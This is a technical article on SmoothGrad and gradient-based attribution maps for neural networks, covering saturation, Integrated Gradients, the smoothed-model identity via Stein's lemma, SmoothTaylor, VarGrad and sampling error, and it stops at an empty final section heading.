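# SmoothGrad as a wrapper for attribution methods, compared with methods that modify gradients

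## Gradient-based attribution and the noise in its maps

An attribution method gives each feature of an input a number for its importance to a machine-learning model's output. A feature may be, for example, a pixel in a photograph or a token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The numbers for one input make up an attribution map, which researchers often display as a heatmap. Maps from the basic methods look noisy. SmoothGrad, which a group at Google published in 2017, makes them look cleaner by running an attribution method on many copies of the same input with random noise added and averaging the results. It doesn't change the method itself, whereas Guided Backprop and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation change how a signal travels back through the network.

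### From class score to heatmap

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. It receives the picture as a list of numbers $x$, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and computes a class score for each label, written $f(x)$ for the label under discussion. It then chooses the label with the highest score. Many classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities that sum to one, but attribution work mostly uses the scores before that conversion. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave a reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated pictures that maximise a class score: the probability of "gazelle" can rise merely because the scores of all the other animals fall.

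A modern classifier is usually a neural network, made of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result through a simple function to the next layer. In vision networks this function is usually the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 0 below zero and 1 above. The class score is therefore a piecewise linear function of the pixels. It is linear while the same units stay on, and its slope can jump when a unit switches on or off.

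The gradient is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, one for each input number $x_i$. Each derivative is the rate at which the class score $f$ changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. Software computes the gradient in a single backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues motivated its use with a linear classifier, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. The pixels with the largest derivatives are the ones that need the least change to affect the score most.

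To draw the plain gradient as a heatmap, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and displayed the result as brightness. The maps contain information about where the object is. By using them to seed a segmentation procedure, they located objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge with 46.4% error, against 29.9% for the winning entry, although they had not trained their network on object locations. The maps they published were already averages over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

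These display choices affect how readable a map is. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet photographs. They suggested this was because a dark ball on a bright background would have negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, though both are equally good evidence for "ball". The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits, which are always white. They also capped values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have derivatives so large that the rest of the map would otherwise look almost black.

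### Saturation and completeness

A derivative measures sensitivity, and sensitivity is not quite the same thing as contribution. In a linear model the contribution of feature $i$ to the score is $w_i x_i$, the weight times the value. The analogue for a network is gradient × input:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input went to zero. The method therefore implicitly compares the input with zero. Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that if black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises it. They also warned that the crisp edges in such maps may come from the photograph rather than the gradient.

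Multiplying by the input does nothing about a more serious defect, saturation: a feature can matter a great deal to the score and still have a derivative near zero, because the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave about the smallest possible example, a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

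Suppose a model has one input, $x$, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so both the plain gradient and gradient × input assign no importance to the model's only feature. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a version with two inputs, either of which can saturate the output on its own. When both equal 1, the gradient is zero for both, and deleting either one does not change the output.

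Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, looks at more than one point. The user chooses a baseline $x'$, an input meant to represent the absence of any signal (for images, usually a black picture), and the method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

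In the one-ReLU example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output. A sum over 20 to 300 points usually comes within 5% of the integral, though Sundararajan and colleagues needed up to 1,000 for a translation network. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) reports a test in which the experimenters could set the degree of saturation, and Integrated Gradients was again much less affected by it than gradient × input.

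The attribution came out at exactly 1 because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions always sum to the difference between the class score at the input and at the baseline, $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$. The plain gradient lacks this property, and gradient × input lacks it in general.

Completeness fixes only the total of the attributions, however. Take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises by 1, and Integrated Gradients credits all of it to $x_1$. A rival rule from the economics of cost sharing gives each feature ½. Both rules are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective". Their paper also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only method with certain properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations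 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, noted that others had found counterexamples to these claims and offered repaired versions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Without a reference answer to check against, it is hard to show that any change to a map improves it.

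### Why the maps look speckled

In a plain gradient map of a photograph, the bright pixels gather loosely around the object, but the map looks grainy, with bright and dark pixels side by side and other bright pixels scattered across empty background. Saturation does not explain this very well, because it accounts for why important pixels stay dark but not why unimportant ones light up.

Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the derivative fluctuates sharply at very small scales. They gradually added a single sample of random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a whole image and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. A person cannot tell the final image from the original, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed a great deal, even relative to the largest derivative anywhere in the image.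 The pixel would therefore have a quite different value in a map computed from the original image than in one computed from a nearly identical image.

There are good reasons to expect such behaviour. Shrikumar and colleagues considered a single ReLU with a bias of −10. As its input passes 10, the output rises gradually from zero, but the derivative jumps from 0 to 1 and gradient × input jumps from 0 to just over 10. A deep network contains a very large number of ReLUs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the correlation between a ReLU network's gradients at two typical inputs halves with every additional layer. By 24 layers, a plot of the gradient looked like white noise. Their analysis covers networks before training, and they expected the effect to weaken during training. The effect is also far milder in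 networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer. Their result therefore makes the conjecture plausible for trained classifiers but does not establish it.

The illustration covers only one pixel, one image and one direction. It also leaves a gap in the argument, because it shows how a derivative varies as the image changes, while speckle is variation between neighbouring pixels of a single image.

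### Artefact or faithful description

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" (2017) offers two possible explanations for the noise in gradient maps. The fluctuations might be "essentially meaningless local variations", in which case a local average would be a better guide than the gradient at a single point. Or the map might faithfully describe a network that really does base its decision on pixels scattered across the picture. The paper favors the first explanation but calls it a conjecture and asks for further evidence. It adds that SmoothGrad might sharpen maps for some other reason, such as a different effect of noise on different textures.

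In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) objected that people were building methods on hypotheses nobody had rigorously verified, and they tested the view that noisy maps are faithful. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. The patch carries no information about the label, and test accuracy barely changed. The trained network's gradient maps were still bright on the patch. This is decent evidence that a bright pixel need not be useful, though Kim and colleagues stressed that it does not make all speckle irrelevant. The gradient was still correct, since the score did respond to small changes in the patch because training had never taught the network to ignore it.

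Other evidence suggests that speckle comes from the network's architecture. Many image networks shrink the picture as it passes through, either by keeping only the largest value in each small block (max-pooling) or by moving a filter several pixels at a time (striding). In a toy example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a uniform 16 × 16 image in steps of two. The gradient of the summed output is a regular pattern of +1 and −1, even though the image has no pattern. In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues found that fine-grained variation in a full-size classifier's gradient jumps at each max-pooling step. The same happens in an untrained network, where the variation cannot reflect anything learned. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced it. When they filtered the fine detail out of the gradient,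 the remainder predicted how the score responds to small changes in the image almost as well as the full gradient did, which suggests that the speckle doesn't carry much of the explanation.

The strongest recent support for reading the noise as faithful to the network comes from Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They addressed the gap in the 2017 illustration with a theorem about data whose neighbouring features are strongly correlated, such as images. The theorem links fine-grained variation across the gradient map to sharp changes in the network's function. They also trained networks that differed only in how much they rounded off the corner of the ReLU. On every dataset, with ten training runs each, sharper corners gave grainier maps on average. They argue that the grain reflects the network's reliance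 on fine detail, and that a method that smooths it away explains a stand-in function instead of the original, leaving what they call an "explanation gap".

That result is partly compatible with the 2017 conjecture, since both groups think the function changes sharply over tiny distances. The theorem connects those changes to the speckle but does not show that they determine the predicted label. Much of the disagreement is over whether an explanation should include the function's small-scale shape at all, and experiments alone will not settle that. The rest is about causes, and ReLU corners and pooling layers may well both contribute.

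### The claim that SmoothGrad fits any method

SmoothGrad makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise to each, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. It does not change the network or the rule for computing the gradient.

Smilkov and colleagues observed that another method could take the gradient's place in SmoothGrad, because the procedure does not depend on how each map is produced. They wrote that it can "augment any gradient-based method". SmoothGrad is then a wrapper, and the method inside it is the base method. Besides the plain gradient, they tried Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, and reported more visually coherent maps for both. They judged this by eye, having said that no ground truth existed for a quantitative evaluation.

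Later papers also treat SmoothGrad as a wrapper. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), a review, describes it as an extension to other methods rather than a standalone method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, class it as post-processing that improves the empirical quality of "almost all" gradient-based explanations. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies it to a new method and justifies this with the 2017 argument about fluctuating gradients.

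SmoothGrad can wrap any method that takes an input and returns a map of fixed size. It runs the method on several noisy copies of the input, for example fifty, and averages the maps. Whether the average is a better account of the network depends on what was wrong with the base method's map. Wrapping does not help with the toy filter from *Smooth Deep Saliency*, because the filter's output is a linear function of the image. The gradient is therefore the same at every noisy copy, and the average has the same speckle as the original.

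## What averaging over noisy inputs computes

When the base method is the plain gradient, SmoothGrad's average converges to the gradient of a blurred version of the model as the number of samples grows. This result does not carry over to most other base methods, so one has to work out what the average describes separately for each method.

### The procedure for any base method

Write $A(x)$ for the map that the base method returns for input $x$. The user picks a class to explain, a noise level $\sigma$ and a sample count $n$, and then:

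1. draws $n$ noise vectors $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$, each with one independent Gaussian number per feature, of mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$;
2. runs the base method on each noisy copy $x + \varepsilon_k$;
3. averages the $n$ maps entry by entry.

$$\mathrm{SG}[A](x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} A(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

Smilkov and colleagues gave this formula with the plain gradient as $A$. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) wrote it out for an arbitrary gradient-based method in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*. The formula does not require gradients. Occlusion, for example, uses only class scores. It covers one patch of a picture at a time with grey and records how far the class score falls, and a user can average its maps over noisy copies of the picture in the same way.

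The base method must accept the noisy copies, so the features must be numbers that still make sense after a small change. Pixel values meet this requirement but words don't, so for text the user has to add the noise to the numbers the network uses to represent each word. Each entry must also refer to the same feature in every map, or averaging the maps is pointless. A method that divides each picture into regions and scores them can fail this requirement, because noise may change the region boundaries. Copying each region's score back onto its pixels fixes the problem. Finally, the class being explained must stay fixed. If the software explains whichever class scores highest on each noisy copy, the average may mix maps for "gazelle" with maps for some other animal.

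The noise level $\sigma$ determines the expected value $\mathbb{E}[A(x+\varepsilon)]$, and increasing the number of samples $n$ only brings the average closer to it.

### The gradient of a smoothed model

Define the smoothed model $f_\sigma$ as the function whose value at $x$ is the average class score over noisy copies of $x$:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, proved that the expected SmoothGrad map is the gradient of this function:

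$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla f_\sigma(x)$$

The proof has two steps. First, write the average as an integral over noisy copies $z$, with $q$ for the Gaussian density of the noise:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \int f(z)\, q(z-x)\, dz$$

Here $x$ appears only inside the density, and the derivative of $q(z-x)$ with respect to $x$ is $\frac{z-x}{\sigma^2}\,q(z-x)$. Since $z - x$ is the noise $\varepsilon$, this gives

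$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The second step is Stein's lemma, a fact about Gaussian variables:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The lemma follows from integration by parts. The product of $\varepsilon$ and the density is, up to a constant, the derivative of the density, so the derivative can be moved onto $f$. The boundary term vanishes because the density decays so fast. Combining the two lines gives the identity.

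This works only if the model's output has no jumps. Wang and colleagues assume that $f$ is locally Lipschitz, which means that around every point there is a limit on how steep it can be. ReLU networks meet this condition, even at their corners. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) states Stein's lemma under a weaker condition, that the derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. That condition is too weak, as shown by a step function that is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the average gradient is zero. But the smoothed function climbs gradually from 0 to 1, and with $\sigma = 1$ its slope at $x = 0.5$ is 0.352. A decision tree's output is made up of such steps, so averaging its gradients gives zero at any noise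 level.

If an input has only two features, the model's output can be drawn as an image, and $f_\sigma$ is that image after a Gaussian blur. For an image classifier, the blurring takes place in the space of possible images. Any reduction in speckle has to come from averaging each pixel's own derivative across noisy copies of the input, because SmoothGrad does not average neighbouring pixels of a map with each other.

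The identity also implies that SmoothGrad can help with saturation only if the noise moves some copies of the input to where the model's slope is nonzero. The earlier model $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ is flat above $x = 1$, so its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. With $\sigma = 1$, about 16% of the noisy copies land below 1, where the slope is 1, and the smoothed gradient is 0.159. With $\sigma = 0.2$, only about three copies in ten million land there, so the smoothed gradient is practically zero.

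A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. If $\sigma$ is 10% of the range of pixel values, a noisy copy typically lies at a distance of $0.1\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39$ times that range from the original, and in so many dimensions almost every copy lies close to that distance. SmoothGrad therefore averages over grainy pictures, and the model's behaviour on the clean one contributes almost nothing, even though the method is commonly called a local average.

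The smoothed model $f_\sigma$ may not give $x$ the same score as the original model $f$. A user can check this without extra gradient calculations, since each one already produces the class score for its noisy copy, and the mean of those scores estimates $f_\sigma(x)$. If the estimate is far from $f(x)$, the map exactly describes a function that scores this input differently from the deployed model. Smoothing limits how fast maps can change as the input changes, but that doesn't remove the difference in scores.

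### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reached a conclusion that looks incompatible with all this: SmoothGrad "does not make gradient smooth". They expanded the average as a Taylor series. With one feature, and with $M$ for the gradient, the series begins

$$\mathbb{E}\big[M(x+\varepsilon)\big] = M(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}M''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}M''''(x) + \dots$$

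The odd terms vanish because the noise is symmetric. Seo and colleagues argued that if SmoothGrad smoothed the gradient, the formula should contain a smoothing term. They found only the original gradient plus a series of higher derivatives, and concluded that the usual explanation was wrong.

But the series as a whole is the smoothing. Suppose the gradient is a wave, $M(x) = \sin(kx)$. Each pair of derivatives multiplies it by $-k^2$, so the series adds up to

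$$\Big(1 - \frac{k^2\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{k^4\sigma^4}{8} - \dots\Big)\sin(kx) = e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}\,\sin(kx)$$

Averaging acts as a Gaussian blur, which suppresses fast variation and mostly preserves slow variation. A slow wave with $k\sigma = 0.5$ keeps 88% of its height, while a fast one with $k\sigma = 3$ keeps about 1%. The expansion is consistent with the 2017 account, because its higher derivatives are large where the gradient fluctuates and cancel the fluctuation.

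The expansion also assumes that the class score has many continuous derivatives, but a ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps between regions. For $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x = 0.5$, the gradient is 1 and every higher derivative is zero, so the series gives 1. The true average gradient with $\sigma = 1$ is 0.691, the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ is positive. The series misses the effect of the noise because that effect comes entirely from the corner at zero, and the derivatives at $x = 0.5$ don't depend on the corner.

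Seo and colleagues acknowledged that most networks are only piecewise differentiable, but argued that networks can closely approximate any smooth function. This isn't enough, because two functions can be close in value but not in slope. For example, a fine zigzag can stay close to a gentle curve while its slope reverses at every corner. SmoothGrad's inventors suspected that trained networks have such sharp slopes on top of small changes in value. The smoothed-model identity needs no derivatives beyond the first, so it is safer to rely on.

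### The same map from a straight-line fit

The left side of Stein's lemma contains only scores and noise, with no gradients, so in principle one can compute the expected SmoothGrad map without differentiating the model. Agarwal and colleagues used this to connect SmoothGrad with LIME, a popular method developed separately. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple model to the results, whose weights serve as the explanation.

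The equivalence holds for a stripped-down version that Agarwal and colleagues call C-LIME, for continuous LIME. It draws its altered copies from a Gaussian centred on $x$, counts them all equally, and fits an ordinary linear function $w \cdot a + b$ by least squares, that is, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot a + b - f(a))^2\big], \qquad a = x + \varepsilon$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $w$ and $b$ to zero gives the standard regression answer, in which each weight is the covariance of the feature with the output, divided by the variance of the feature:

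$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(a_i, f(a)\big)}{\sigma^2}$$

By Stein's lemma, the right-hand side is the $i$-th entry of the expected SmoothGrad map. SmoothGrad applied to the plain gradient therefore returns the slopes of the best linear fit to the model over the noisy inputs. The map does not show how good this fit is, and the fit may be poor if the model is strongly nonlinear over those inputs.

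Agarwal and colleagues tested the result on small networks trained on one simulated data set and two real ones, about company bankruptcies and online shopping, with at most 15 features. The SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations had converged by about 100 samples. SmoothGrad's explanations stabilized with fewer samples than C-LIME's and varied less between nearby inputs.

On images, SmoothGrad would converge far faster than C-LIME's regression. Fifty noisy images give a regression fifty equations for 150,528 unknown weights, so it has no unique solution, but they give SmoothGrad fifty derivatives for every pixel value. This is consistent with the sample counts Agarwal and colleagues derived, which grow only logarithmically with the number of features for SmoothGrad but slightly faster than linearly for C-LIME.

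The result doesn't cover LIME as people normally run it, because the usual software first sorts continuous features into bins, and the original method weights samples by their distance from $x$ and favours explanations with few features. A common change to C-LIME, adding a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared size of the weights, shrinks every weight by the same factor, $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, so the ranking of features stays the same.

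### Why other base methods break the identity

For the plain gradient, it makes no difference whether one smooths the model and then takes the gradient, or takes gradients at noisy copies and then averages. For most methods the order matters. The model $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is enough to show it. At $x = 0.5$ with $\sigma = 1$ the results are:

| Base method | Original model, no noise | Smooth the model, then apply the method | Apply the method to noisy copies, then average |
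|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5 | 0.346 | 0.698 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 0.299 | 0.698 |
| Squared gradient | 1 | 0.478 | 0.691 |

The last column is what the wrapper computes, and it matches the column before it only in the first row.

Take gradient × input. Smoothing first gives a slope of 0.691, and multiplying by the clean input gives 0.5 × 0.691 = 0.346. Wrapping the complete method multiplies each noisy slope by its own noisy input. The copies with the largest inputs are also the ones with the ReLU switched on, so the products are bigger than the separate averages suggest, and their mean is 0.698. In general, applying the first step of the proof to $\partial f/\partial x_i$ instead of $f$ gives

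$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(x_i+\varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\Big] = x_i\,\frac{\partial f_\sigma(x)}{\partial x_i} + \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 f_\sigma(x)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

The extra term measures how sharply the smoothed model curves in the direction of feature $i$. In the example it is 0.352, more than half of the total. Gradient × input always gives a feature with the value zero an attribution of zero, but in the wrapped version this term can make the attribution non-zero. "SmoothGrad times input" is therefore ambiguous, and its two readings differ by a factor of two in this small model.

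Two properties of the plain gradient make the order of averaging and taking the gradient irrelevant. The gradient of a sum of models is the sum of their gradients. The gradient also depends only on how the model behaves around the input, so moving the input has the same effect as moving the model the opposite way. Any attribution method with both properties gives the same result in either order. Gradient × input has only the first property, because it multiplies the gradient by the input's actual position.

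Taking absolute values before averaging breaks the first property. Consider $f(x) = |x|$, which a network can build from two ReLUs, again at $x = 0.5$ with $\sigma = 1$. The slope is +1 on 69.1% of the noisy copies and −1 on the rest. Averaging the slopes and then taking the absolute value gives 0.383, while taking absolute values first gives 1. Taking them first can never give a smaller result, because slopes of opposite sign no longer cancel. Many heatmaps show absolute values, but they show the magnitude of the smoothed model's gradient only if the program takes absolute values after averaging.

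Methods that change the backward pass, such as Guided Backprop, produce maps that depend on how a network is built from layers as well as on the scores it produces. The smoothed model is an average over inputs and has no layers of its own, so it has no Guided Backprop map to compare with the result of wrapping Guided Backprop in SmoothGrad.

### Integrated Gradients inside the wrapper

When the base method is Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline $x'$, each noisy copy gets its own straight line, and the point at position $\alpha$ on it is

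$$x' + \alpha(x + \varepsilon - x') = \big[x' + \alpha(x-x')\big] + \alpha\varepsilon$$

The noise has standard deviation $\alpha\sigma$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input. It grows from zero at the baseline to full strength at the input, so the lines fan out and gradients near the baseline get almost no smoothing. The factor in front of the integral also becomes noisy, since it is now $x_i + \varepsilon_i - x'_i$.

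Completeness survives in an altered form. Each noisy map sums to $f(x+\varepsilon_k) - f(x')$, and so the average map sums to the mean of these differences, which tends to

$$f_\sigma(x) - f(x')$$

The attributions sum to the smoothed model's score at the input minus the original model's score at the baseline. In the single-ReLU example, they sum to 0.698, but the output rises by only 0.5. A user can again measure the mismatch by comparing the mean score on the noisy copies with the score on the clean input.

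Adding the same noise to the baseline as to the input shifts the whole line without spreading it and keeps the factor in front at $x_i - x'_i$, so the average is exactly the Integrated Gradients map of the smoothed model. This version is mathematically tidier, but its entries sum to $f_\sigma(x) - f_\sigma(x')$, which in the example is 0.299 rather than the original 0.5. Goh and colleagues describe a third arrangement, which leaves the input alone and averages over several baselines of random noise. Its entries sum to the original score $f(x)$ minus the average baseline score.

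### SmoothTaylor

Goh and colleagues wanted a method that avoids the choice of a baseline altogether. They started from Taylor's theorem, which estimates the score at $x$ from the score and gradient at another point $z$:

$$f(x) \approx f(z) + \nabla f(z)\cdot(x - z)$$

The product on the right is a sum with one term per feature, the derivative times the distance, and each term is an attribution for its feature, relative to $z$. Because it is unclear which $z$ to use, they draw many and average. With $R$ points $z^{(r)}$, this gives SmoothTaylor:

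$$\mathrm{ST}_i(x) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(x_i - z_i^{(r)}\big)\frac{\partial f(z^{(r)})}{\partial x_i}$$

SmoothTaylor resembles Integrated Gradients in multiplying gradients by a distance from a reference, but it multiplies each gradient by its own distance before averaging, and its points form a cloud instead of a line. The points should lie close enough to $x$ for the Taylor estimate to be tolerable and far enough away for the fluctuations of the gradient to cancel. Goh and colleagues therefore borrowed SmoothGrad's recipe, $z = x + \varepsilon$, and stated as a theorem that SmoothTaylor is then SmoothGrad with the gradient times the noise as its base method. The sign needs correcting, since $x - z$ equals $-\varepsilon$. The base method is also unusual for SmoothGrad because it needs the original input as well as the noisy one.

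The bridge is sound as algebra, but the limit is odd. By the same calculation as for gradient × input, the expected SmoothTaylor map is

$$-\sigma^2\,\frac{\partial^2 f_\sigma(x)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

so it measures curvature alone. For a linear model it is zero for every feature, however large the weights. Completeness is not much comfort either. Goh and colleagues write that SmoothTaylor "loosely satisfies" it, but the total that the attributions approximate is the difference between the score at $x$ and the average score at the $z$ points, and their derivation assumes that this is close to zero.

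They nevertheless reported sharper maps than those of Integrated Gradients. This may be partly because they used 100 to 200 points and ranked pixels by absolute value. In a linear model, averaging over a finite sample gives each feature an attribution equal to its weight times a small random number. Ignoring the sign and averaging over a patch of pixels roughly recovers the size of the weights. That signal would fade as $R$ increased, whereas one expects an estimate to improve with more points.

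### Squares and variances

The wrapper does not have to end with a mean. Write $A_i^{(k)}$ for the $i$-th entry of the map for noisy copy $k$. Two variants combine the same maps differently:

$$\text{SmoothGrad:}\quad m_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k A_i^{(k)}$$

$$\text{SmoothGrad-Squared:}\quad s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \big(A_i^{(k)}\big)^2$$

$$\text{VarGrad:}\quad v_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \big(A_i^{(k)} - m_i\big)^2$$

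Multiplying out the last square gives $v_i = s_i - m_i^2$, or

$$s_i = m_i^2 + v_i$$

SmoothGrad-Squared is the square of the ordinary SmoothGrad map plus the VarGrad map, exactly and for any base method. In the single-ReLU example the mean gradient is 0.691, its square is 0.478 and the variance is 0.213, which add up to 0.691 again. (The mean and the mean square coincide here only because each gradient is 0 or 1.)

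Whether squaring happens before or after averaging affects how pixels rank. Squaring the finished SmoothGrad map changes its contrast but keeps the pixels in order of absolute value. Squaring each noisy map before averaging can reverse that order. Suppose one pixel's derivative is 0.5 on every noisy copy, while another's is +1 on half the copies and −1 on the other half. SmoothGrad gives them 0.5 and 0, SmoothGrad-Squared gives them 0.25 and 1, and VarGrad gives them 0 and 1. Both variants rank the fluctuating pixel higher, although SmoothGrad was originally meant to average such fluctuations away. Experiments that remove pixels and retrain the model can test whether the higher rank is deserved.

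Seo and colleagues also claimed that VarGrad is independent of the gradient, because their series for it contains only higher derivatives. The series has the same problem with ReLU networks as before, but a version of the point holds exactly without it. Adding a linear function $c \cdot x$ to the model shifts every noisy gradient by $c$, so the SmoothGrad map shifts by $c$ and the VarGrad map does not change. For a purely linear model, VarGrad is zero everywhere, even for a feature that determines the whole output. Their further statement that VarGrad has no relation to the gradient map goes too far, since VarGrad measures the variance of the gradient across noisy copies of the input and leaves out only the part of the gradient that all the copies share.

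### Sampling error

With a finite number of copies, the average differs from its limit by chance. The typical size of the error at pixel $i$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{v_i}{n}}$$

where $v_i$ is the variance of that pixel's value across noisy copies. With the plain gradient as the base method, VarGrad is therefore an estimate of how uncertain each pixel of the SmoothGrad map is. In the single-ReLU example the standard deviation is 0.46, so 50 samples give 0.691 with a typical error of 0.065, and it takes 200 samples to halve that. The running cost grows in proportion to $n$ while the error falls only with its square root. This fits what Smilkov and colleagues saw when they increased the sample count, which was little visible change beyond 50. Some of the speckle in a SmoothGrad map made from few samples is simply sampling error, and it will differ the next time someone runs the program.

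Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, put the sampling and the smoothing into one formula. They separate the kernel $\varphi$, which sets how much weight the smoothing gives to each displacement $t$, from the distribution $p$, from which the program draws the displacements:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\nabla f(x - t_i)\,\varphi(t_i)}{p(t_i)}$$

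The kernel determines what the average converges to, and the sampling distribution determines how quickly it converges. If both are the same Gaussian, the weights on the samples cancel and the result is SmoothGrad. Other kernels give other smoothing methods, and Zhou and colleagues constructed four. Applying the idea to the network's weights instead of its input covers NoiseGrad, which averages gradients over randomly altered copies of the model.

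Zhou and colleagues mistakenly define a permissible kernel as one that is zero outside some bounded region, which excludes the Gaussian. This doesn't affect SmoothGrad, because the proof by Wang and colleagues handles Gaussian noise directly. More importantly, the framework explains what the average converges to but gives no reason to prefer it as an explanation. Zhou and colleagues noted that there was no guarantee that a smoothed gradient represents the original faithfully. The user also has to choose the kernel. Sarpong and Commey count a similar choice, the distribution of perturbations, among the assumptions that define an attribution and that papers should report.

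The square-root rule applies to any base method whose values have a finite variance. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, worked out the details for Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes relevance back through the layers and divides it among each unit's inputs. Their analysis is intended for both SmoothGrad-style noise and a practice from medical imaging, where analysts average maps over versions of a picture with altered colours. LRP averages converge at the same $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate as gradient averages, but with a different constant in front. The bound for gradients grows with the size of the network's weights, while the bound for the variant called LRP-β does not, because each layer divides relevance in proportions that stay the same if all of the layer's weights are multiplied by ten.

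In the simplest case, β = 0, every entry of the map lies between 0 and 1, so a standard inequality guarantees that 738 samples bring any one entry within 0.05 of its limit with 95% probability. But the entries sum to at most 1, so in an image with 150,528 input values the average entry is below 0.00001, far smaller than an error of 0.05. For β above zero, the bound on the range of values also grows exponentially with depth. With β = 1 and 16 layers it is about 3 billion, and the number of samples needed for the guarantee grows with the square of the bound. These are worst-case figures, and real maps presumably need far fewer samples. The analysis gives a reason to expect that large weights won't slow the convergence of LRP averages, but it doesn't provide a practical way to choose the number of samples.

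## Methods that change the backward pass instead

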